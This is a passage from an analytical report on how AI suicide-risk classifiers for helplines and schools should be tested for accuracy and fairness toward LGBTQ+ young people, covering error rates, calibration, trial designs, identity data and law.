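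The other view is that real differences in group risk are information, and that ignoring them makes predictions worse. GPT-4o gave this kind of reason when it explained its recommendations. The argument has some force. Suppose a student's message contains signs that are twice as common among students who have considered suicide as among those who have not. In the CDC's 2023 survey, 41% of lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students had considered it, and 13% of heterosexual students. Multiplying the odds by two gives

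0.41/0.59 × 2 = 1.39, or a probability of 58%

0.13/0.87 × 2 = 0.30, or a probability of 23%

A program that ignored identity would give both students the same probability, too low for one and too high for the other.

But this calculation assumes that the national base rate applies to whoever is writing. On the Israeli helpline, phrases about LGBTQ-related stress were associated with a lower chance of suicidal thoughts, so a model that relied on national averages would have adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction. The calculation also assumes that the message does not already reflect the difference in risk between the groups. If a gay student is at higher risk because classmates bully him, and he writes about the bullying, raising the estimate again because he is gay counts the same risk twice.

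The differences in group risk are also too small to justify the largest effects. Even among the CDC's students, one group's rate is about three times the other's, and that difference alone would not explain six or seven times as many referrals. Asking every patient directly about suicidal thoughts would tell a doctor more than knowing the patient's sexual orientation does.

There is a stronger case for considering a writer's identity when suggesting help than when rating risk. In Goel and colleagues' test, 15% to 28% of answers to LGBTQ+ writers suggested a specialised service, most often The Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline. A rule requiring the same answer regardless of identity would count this as bias, although some young people will contact only an LGBTQ+ line. When the team gave the models a crisis protocol written with a clinician, the share of answers that blamed identity fell below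 1%, but the models also engaged less with identity overall. A better test would require the risk rating to stay the same and allow the suggested help to differ.

### One threshold, unequal errors

A program can ignore identity and still make more mistakes about one group. Suppose it gives every student a score of either 10% or 60%, based only on what they write. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both LGBTQ+ students and other students, so in each group 10% of those who score 10% are suicidal, as are 60% of those who score 60%. The school flags everyone who scores above 50%. The base rates in this example are invented but close to the CDC's.

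| | LGBTQ+ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suicidal | 400 (40%) | 150 (15%) |
| Flagged | 600 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 360 | 60 |
| False flags | 240 | 40 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-suicidal students flagged | 240 of 600 (40%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |
| Share of suicidal students missed | 40 of 400 (10%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

Flagged students are equally likely to be suicidal in both groups, but non-suicidal LGBTQ+ students are about eight times as likely to be flagged as other non-suicidal students. Suicidal students who are not LGBTQ+ are six times as likely to be missed as those who are. The program would still pass a counterfactual test perfectly, because it always gives the same text the same score.

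The conflict follows from how the measures are related:

false-flag rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision)/precision × base rate/(1 − base rate)

If a program has the same precision and sensitivity for two groups with different base rates, its false-flag rates for them must differ, unless it makes no false flags. Better training can make all three measures equal only by eliminating false flags.

The school could make the false-flag rates match by acting on only about 70 of the 600 flags, which would bring the LGBTQ+ rate down to 5%. Because nothing distinguishes students who have the same score, it would have to choose them at random, and about 90% of suicidal LGBTQ+ students would go without help.

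Which inequality is worse depends on what happens after a flag. A helpline can accept extra false flags to miss fewer people in danger, but if a school phones parents after each flag, the same 240 false flags could out students who were never suicidal.

### Labels are not how young people write

All these tests use written cases or posts with an artificial identity label, and most of the medical cases describe adults. Real teenagers usually mention a girlfriend, a new name or a fight about a haircut instead of beginning a message with "I'm bisexual", and a model may respond differently to these hints than to a label. Testoni and Calixto give this as one reason deleting identity from a patient's record is not a reliable fix.

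Goel and colleagues added identity labels to posts that real people had written. They left out posts that already mentioned sexual orientation, gender identity or several other identities, because the added label could have contradicted what the post said. Their test therefore excludes people who wrote about being gay or transgender in their own words. It also cannot detect mistakes that in-group humour or reclaimed slurs might cause, because adding a label does not change the rest of the post.

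More realistic changes can alter the facts of the case. Suppose a boy writes that his father has found messages from his girlfriend. Changing "girlfriend" to "boyfriend" replaces only one word, but the second boy may be in danger at home, and a model that rates his message as more urgent could be right. Someone who knows such families has to judge whether each pair of messages describes the same situation.

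A model that passes a counterfactual test can still be wrong about many LGBTQ+ young people, as Phi-4-mini's result shows. Finding out how many would require error rates by group on real contacts, like those The Trevor Project calculated for its own queue. Calculating these rates would require identity data, which counterfactual tests don't need.

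## How a tool should be validated before use

Before a service relies on a model, it needs evidence that the predictions are accurate and that acting on them helps people. The evidence so far on forecasts of suicide and self-harm is discouraging.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and about 249,000 suicides or hospital-treated episodes of self-harm. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or national registers.

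| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

(Cohort studies follow a whole group of people. Case-control studies compare known cases with people chosen for comparison, which tends to exaggerate accuracy. All the precision figures use base rates from the cohort studies, between 0.7% and 2.1%.)

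In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, and most of the people they flagged did neither. These errors occurred even with an AUC of 0.80, which many articles present as a good result. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets intensive treatment, and no better than the older risk questionnaires.

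NICE, the body that advises England's health service, tells staff in its guideline *Self-harm* (2022) not to use risk tools or scales, such as questionnaires, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. NICE wants staff to assess what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

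Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, object that the evidence review behind this advice included only two studies. They identify five models that performed well on new data. But of the 167 models in their own review, only 14 had been externally validated, and developers had checked calibration for only 15. Developers had rebalanced the training data for 41 models, which inflates predicted risks, and corrected the predictions afterwards for only one of them.

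Spittal and colleagues excluded studies of suicidal thoughts and self-reported attempts, so their figures do not directly show how well a classifier detects suicidal thoughts in a message. The figures are relevant to any claim that such a classifier can forecast who will go to hospital or die.

### Why ordering a queue is a different task

Detecting a crisis someone is describing now can be much easier than forecasting one. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads messages from adult patients of an American telehealth provider. It uses a word list to pick out possible crisis messages, then scores them with a logistic regression. Crises included suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else. Only about one message in 180 described a crisis, yet two-thirds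 of the system's flags were correct.

Counsellors on a busy helpline have to decide whom to answer first, with or without a model. *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models*, which defends a tool that estimates suicide risk after self-harm, argues that critics confuse the accuracy of a prediction with the fairness of how people use it, and blame the tool for shortages that would exist anyway. In *Precision psychiatry*, Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2026) are much more sceptical of risk models as guides to treatment, but they accept that such models can help with triage if nobody presents them as more than that.

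Spittal and colleagues also criticise using these tools to prioritise people for care. They argue that with a high threshold, expensive care goes mostly to the wrong people, while most of those who needed it miss out. They also cite a simulation in which cognitive behavioural therapy was cost-effective if the test used to allocate it had a sensitivity of at least 36% and a specificity of 95%. The pooled models meet that standard for self-harm, so the disagreement is partly about values, because a test can be cost-effective for a health service even if it misses most of the people who would have benefited.

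This objection is weaker on a helpline, because people in the standard queue still reach a counsellor. It is stronger where many people give up before reaching one, as callers to the federal LGBTQ+ line did, because the order of the queue then partly determines who gets help. A service that gave unflagged people a shorter chat, or a chatbot instead of a person, would be going against NICE's advice.

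### The stages, and what should stop a project

| Stage | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and the outcome | Nobody can say what staff will do differently after a flag |
| 2. Check the labels | Trained readers often disagree, or the labels mainly record how staff responded |
| 3. Test on later data and at another service | The model misses too many cases, or a simple rule does as well |
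| 4. Measure calibration and precision at the live base rate | Staff could not handle the false flags, or the flags would do more harm than good |
| 5. Run a silent trial | Live results fall short, or one group bears most of the errors |
| 6. Run a controlled trial | People get help no sooner, or the tool outs some of them |
| 7. Keep monitoring | Error rates pass the agreed limits, or the supplier changes the model without a new test |

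The team should set the limits in writing before it sees any results. After two years of work, almost any sensitivity can look acceptable.

A tool's purpose should be stated as a decision, such as choosing which waiting person a counsellor answers next, rather than as a general aim like "detect suicide risk". That decision implies an outcome to measure, which is how long high-risk people wait. Many developers skip this step. For 41% of the models and validations that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed, it was unclear when anyone was meant to use the prediction.

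At least two trained readers should check the labels by rating the same few hundred contacts without seeing the model's output. Some of the readers should know how LGBTQ+ young people write. Agreement between readers does not make a label accurate if the label depends on what staff did. In *Text Psychometrics*, a study of Crisis Text Line conversations, the highest-risk group consisted of conversations that led to a call to the emergency services. Supervisors could make that call when a texter was in immediate danger and could not agree on a safety plan. A transgender boy who fears the police may play down the danger, and his conversation would get a lower risk label.

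Labels based on later events can mislead too. Krishnadas and colleagues recall a model from the 1990s that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals routinely gave them intensive care. If a helpline follows up its high-risk texters closely and few of them attempt suicide, a model trained on the attempts could learn that people who write like them are safe.

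Testing the model at another helpline might not reveal this mistake. If that helpline also follows up its high-risk texters, its data will contain the same misleading pattern and the model will appear to pass. External validation can therefore show that a model predicts accurately at other services, but not that acting on its predictions will help anyone.

### Precision at the live base rate

In *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning*, Hertel, Strahm and colleagues (2026) used clinical assessments of 255 patients aged 12 to 17 at a German clinic for self-harm and risk-taking to predict who would attempt suicide in the next two years. In that time, 38% of the patients did. The best model had a precision of 67%, meaning that 67% of the patients it flagged attempted suicide. That is about four times the 17% precision that Spittal and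 colleagues found for self-harm.

The high precision comes from the high base rate. With a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 82%, the model was about 3.1 times as likely to flag patients who later attempted suicide as those who did not. In the pooled cohort studies of self-harm, the same ratio was 9.4. At the 2.1% base rate of those studies, only about 6% of the German model's flags would be correct. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that the high attempt rate may have raised their precision.

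Calibration needs the same check. Swaminathan and colleagues trained their model on 721 messages, of which 31% were crises. In live use, the rate was 5% among messages that passed the word list, and the model overestimated many of the risks. In the published calibration figures, messages given a 30% probability of being a crisis were crises about 10% of the time. This error did not matter much for flagging, because the team had set the threshold at 1% to miss very few crises. It would matter if staff used the percentages to decide whom to call.

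### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores live contacts, but nobody handling those contacts sees the scores. The team later compares the scores with what counsellors concluded. This exposes problems that stored data can hide, such as blank forms, delays and unfamiliar slang.

A model can perform very differently on stored and live data. Swaminathan and colleagues' model had a specificity of 12% on stored messages and 97% in live use for messages that passed the word list. The stored non-crisis messages were unusually hard to classify because the team had taken many of them from the week before a crisis, when patients were often already distressed. A different choice of examples could just as easily make a poor model look good.

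In the live test, specialists who judged a flagged message knew that the system had flagged it, so the test was not silent. The number of missed crises is also uncertain, because the article's table lists 28 crisis messages that the word list did not pass on, while the text describes four. If the table is right, the system caught about 92% of crises, not the published 97.5%.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all of them reported measures such as AUC and precision, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was clinically true on site. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), there are no formal guidelines for running these trials, and the researchers would like the trials to be mandatory.

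A silent trial is harder to justify for suicide than for most conditions, because the model may flag somebody in danger whom staff have overlooked. The risk is small on a helpline, since a counsellor talks to everyone who stays in the queue. At the end of each day, a clinician outside the trial could also review the cases where the model and staff disagreed, and step in if necessary. In a school, there may be nobody else assessing the student, and a silent trial would collect students' private writing about suicide without helping them, so a school that cannot provide daily clinical review should not run one.

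### Testing whether flags help

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested a model silently before running a randomised trial in neurology clinics at an American hospital. The model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the clinician got either a pop-up alert or a quiet note on the patient's record. Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with the note.

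The trial shows that the way a flag appears can matter a great deal, but not that flags prevent suicide attempts. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients, but the hospital's records showed none. Either the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics or the patients who attempted suicide went elsewhere for treatment. The patients were 59 years old on average, so the result may not apply to services for young people.

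*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial whose main outcome is suicide attempts within 90 or 180 days of a visit. It covers mental health clinics in three American health systems. All the clinics start without the risk model and adopt it in random order, so each can be compared with its own earlier period and with clinics that have not yet adopted the model. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, and no results appear to have been published.

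A helpline could test a tool by randomising whole shifts, ordering the queue by risk on some nights and by arrival on others. It cannot simply randomise individual callers, because moving one person forward pushes others back. Researchers would compare how long high-risk people waited, how many gave up waiting, and how many received further care. With consent, they could follow up a few months later to ask about suicide attempts.

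Randomly choosing which shifts use the tool would be clearly better than comparing results before and after launch. Swaminathan and colleagues report that specialists reached flagged messages in a median of 8 to 13 minutes after launch, compared with an average of more than nine hours before. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compares a median with an average, and it had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from new staff or procedures.

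Researchers running the trial should also ask every participant whether anyone has learned something private about them because they used the service. This question can detect outing without requiring participants to say that they are LGBTQ+. The researchers should ask it through a channel that family members are unlikely to see.

### After launch

Flags can change the labels that staff produce. A counsellor who sees a flag may look harder for danger, and may look less carefully when there is none. If the team retrains the model on those labels, the model may learn to repeat its own mistakes. The team could get some independent labels by hiding the flag from the counsellor in a small random share of conversations, after the queue is ordered.

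The team should also search regularly for missed cases, for example by having trained readers rate a random sample of unflagged contacts each month. It should rerun a fixed set of test messages whenever the supplier updates the model, and add new messages as slang changes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found only limited evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

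### How many contacts a subgroup needs

A service that wants to know whether its model misses more transgender than cisgender users needs enough high-risk people in both groups. The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

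If 10% of contacts are high-risk and the subgroup makes up 5% of contacts, only one contact in 200 is a high-risk contact from the subgroup. The service would therefore need 246 × 200 = 49,200 contacts.

| What the service wants to know about the subgroup | People needed from it | Total contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80%, to within 5 points | 246 high-risk | 49,200 |
| Sensitivity of 80%, to within 10 points | 62 high-risk | 12,400 |
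| Whether sensitivity is 70% rather than the 80% for everyone else | about 170 high-risk | about 34,000 |
| Specificity of 90%, to within 5 points | 139 not high-risk | about 3,100 |

(The third row assumes 80% power and a 5% significance level.)

Few services have so many contacts. The 17,564 chats in the Israeli helpline study would include about 88 high-risk members of such a subgroup, enough for a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Swaminathan and colleagues' data included 557 crises in a month, and about 4% of patients had their gender recorded as "other". If crises were as common in that group as in the rest, collecting 246 from it would take about 11 months. That sample would still leave out transgender people recorded as male or female.

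False alarms are much quicker to measure than misses because most contacts are not high-risk. A small service can find out within a few thousand contacts whether its model wrongly flags transgender users more often than other users. This question is also the more urgent one for a school.

Several helplines could also pool their results. Each would count its own hits and misses by group and share only the totals, so no transcript or identity record leaves the service. This works only if the helplines label risk the same way. Small totals would still need protection, since an error rate for four people could reveal something about each of them.

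Statistical models can make an uncertain result more stable by pulling it towards the overall average. Suppose the tool found 6 of 10 high-risk transgender users, compared with 80% of everyone else. If the analysis gives the overall rate of about 80% the weight of 40 extra cases, the estimate becomes (6 + 32) / 50 = 76%. This is more stable than the original 60%, but it could hide a real gap, so the team should publish the raw counts too.

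When none of this is feasible, the service should say that it does not know whether its model works equally well for the group. It can still use the model in ways that limit the harm from a miss. A maximum wait for the standard queue limits the delay for everyone the model misses, including people in groups too small to measure. Experts who read each known miss may also notice a pattern, such as several messages that used the same reclaimed word, long before there are enough cases to confirm it statistically.

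Overlapping groups make the problem harder. If Black transgender users were 0.5% of contacts, the first calculation would require 492,000 contacts. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review, notes that fairness checks often neglect both uncertainty and overlapping identities.

### Recording identity or inferring it

To compare groups, a service can ask people about their identity or use software to infer it from what they or others have written.

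The largest example of inference is *Sexual and Gender Minority Status and Suicide Mortality* (Yin, Workman and colleagues, 2024), which searched the clinical notes of 8.8 million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The software found notes with terms such as "gay" and "transgender", used rules to identify clear statements, and passed the remaining notes to a trained classifier. In testing, it had a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 92% and a precision of 86%.

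The software labelled 200,834 veterans as LGBT and 437,689 as not LGBT. At a precision of 86%, about 28,000 of the people labelled LGBT were not. For the other 93% of patients, the notes did not show whether they were LGBT, because some had never told a clinician and some clinicians had not written it down.

After adjustment for more than 200 other factors, veterans whose notes showed whether they were LGBT had a lower risk of suicide than those whose status was unknown. The result was almost the same for those identified as LGBT and those identified as not LGBT. Yin and colleagues suggest that patients whose notes mention their identity may be more involved in their care. Using these labels to check a suicide model for bias would therefore test it mainly on people who talk openly to clinicians, and could miss its failures on everyone else.

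Inferring identity from crisis messages would have a similar flaw, because it would find only the young people who write about their identity. The words they use to do so may well also affect a suicide classifier's output, so its error rates for this group could differ from those for LGBTQ+ users as a whole.

| | Voluntary self-report | Inference from text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | People willing to answer | People whose identity appears in the text |
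| Main source of error | Some groups may decline more often | Wrong labels, and silence treated as information |
| Choice | People can refuse | People may never know |
| Risk of outing | A leak reveals what they chose to tell the service | A leak can reveal what they chose not to tell it |

Self-reported identity is the better choice for a helpline. The service can ask after the conversation, explain that the answer is for checking fairness, and store it apart from the transcript under a random code. It can delete the individual answers once the team has counted the errors. It can also check, without guessing anyone's identity, whether people who declined to answer waited longer or got different risk ratings from those who answered.

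In a school, even a voluntary question about sexual orientation or gender identity can put students at risk if staff or parents could see the answers. Developers should test school tools on data from adult volunteers or teenagers in a confidential study, not on the school's own records. Such a test would be less realistic, but the school would not have to create a list of its LGBTQ+ students.

Yin and colleagues had approval from ethics boards and did not need the veterans' consent. A list like theirs remains sensitive long after the research ends because politics can change, as they did in 2025 with the executive order on recognising only two sexes.

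### What the law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use such data, such as explicit consent, the provision of health care, or research with safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to information that reveals sexual orientation indirectly. A label inferred from the word "girlfriend" therefore has the same protection as an answer about sexual orientation on a form. The regulation does not name gender identity, but details of a medical transition are health data.

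The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use data on sexual orientation to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. They must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The Act bans software that infers sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces, but the ban does not cover ordinary text.

Under EU law, whether a suicide classifier counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. Software intended to diagnose or predict illness is treated as a medical device, and most such devices that use AI and need an independent check are high-risk. Systems for emergency patient triage are also high-risk, but a classifier used in a charity's chat queue may fall outside both definitions. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, activity logs and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements, so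 developers need to check which ones apply at launch.

American law depends more on who holds the data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers most health care providers, insurers and their contractors, but not many helplines and chatbot companies. Student records usually come under FERPA instead. Some states fill part of the gap with laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which restricts how organisations outside HIPAA collect health data.

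The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress exempted some tools that advise health professionals, provided the professionals can check the basis for the advice themselves. The exemption does not cover tools that advise patients or their families. Even for a silent trial, the ethics board must decide whether the software is a device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

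FDA authorisation does not prove that a tool helps patients. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere.

### Three checklists

Researchers have written standards for different points in this process. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for articles about prediction models. Researchers who follow it must report who was in the data, how they defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing answers, how well the model performed overall and for important subgroups, and any involvement of patients and the public. An article can meet every requirement and still describe a bad model, but readers will be able to tell that the model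 is bad. Only nine of the 53 studies in Spittal and colleagues' review reported following the original TRIPOD or a similar guideline.

PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether to believe a model's results. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it, as set out in *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and a serious weakness in any of these areas leads to an overall rating of high risk of bias. They should identify flaws such as the krisenchat team's use of test data to decide when to stop training. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a 2026 review, applied PROBAST+AI to models based on social media and rated several at high risk of bias, partly because of how the researchers had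 selected participants.

DECIDE-AI is for small studies in which staff first use a tool with real patients. Researchers must report how the tool fits into the work, how people use it, what errors occur and how they monitor safety. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes similar stages for heart medicine, recommends that such studies examine how often staff override the model or trust it too much. On a helpline, researchers could check whether counsellors spend less time asking about suicide when the model has not flagged someone. None of the three standards sets a minimum sensitivity or an acceptable number of false alarms.

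### Who sets the threshold

That decision depends on how people value the consequences, and LGBTQ+ young people will live with them. Stumbo and colleagues report that patients and clinicians worry about risk models leading to coercive or inappropriate treatment.

A helpline could choose its threshold by asking a panel of young people about consequences, since few people can say whether they prefer 0.1 or 0.3. It could ask how many callers it may move up the queue needlessly to reach one high-risk person sooner. If the panel accepts nine, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, by the same reasoning as for net benefit. For calls to parents, the panel might accept only one mistaken call for every four justified ones, which implies a threshold of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. These thresholds make sense only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and the threshold for calls to parents may show that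 the model should never trigger one by itself.

The panel should see how many people the model is likely to flag wrongly and how many at-risk people it is likely to miss. Its members should also help decide who reads a flagged message and what a parent is told. Clinicians remain responsible for people's safety and may need to overrule the panel, but if they do, they should publish their reasons. The service should need the panel's agreement to use the flags for a new purpose, such as alerting schools.

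A panel of openly LGBTQ+ volunteers would leave out the people with the most to lose from being outed. Anonymous online sessions would let them take part, and an ethics board could waive parental permission, as one did for the British survey of LGBTQ+ youth. The service should also invite people who have had a bad experience of being flagged or visited by the police. They may want a much higher threshold for flagging than people who wish somebody had noticed sooner, and the service will need to hear from both groups before it chooses one.
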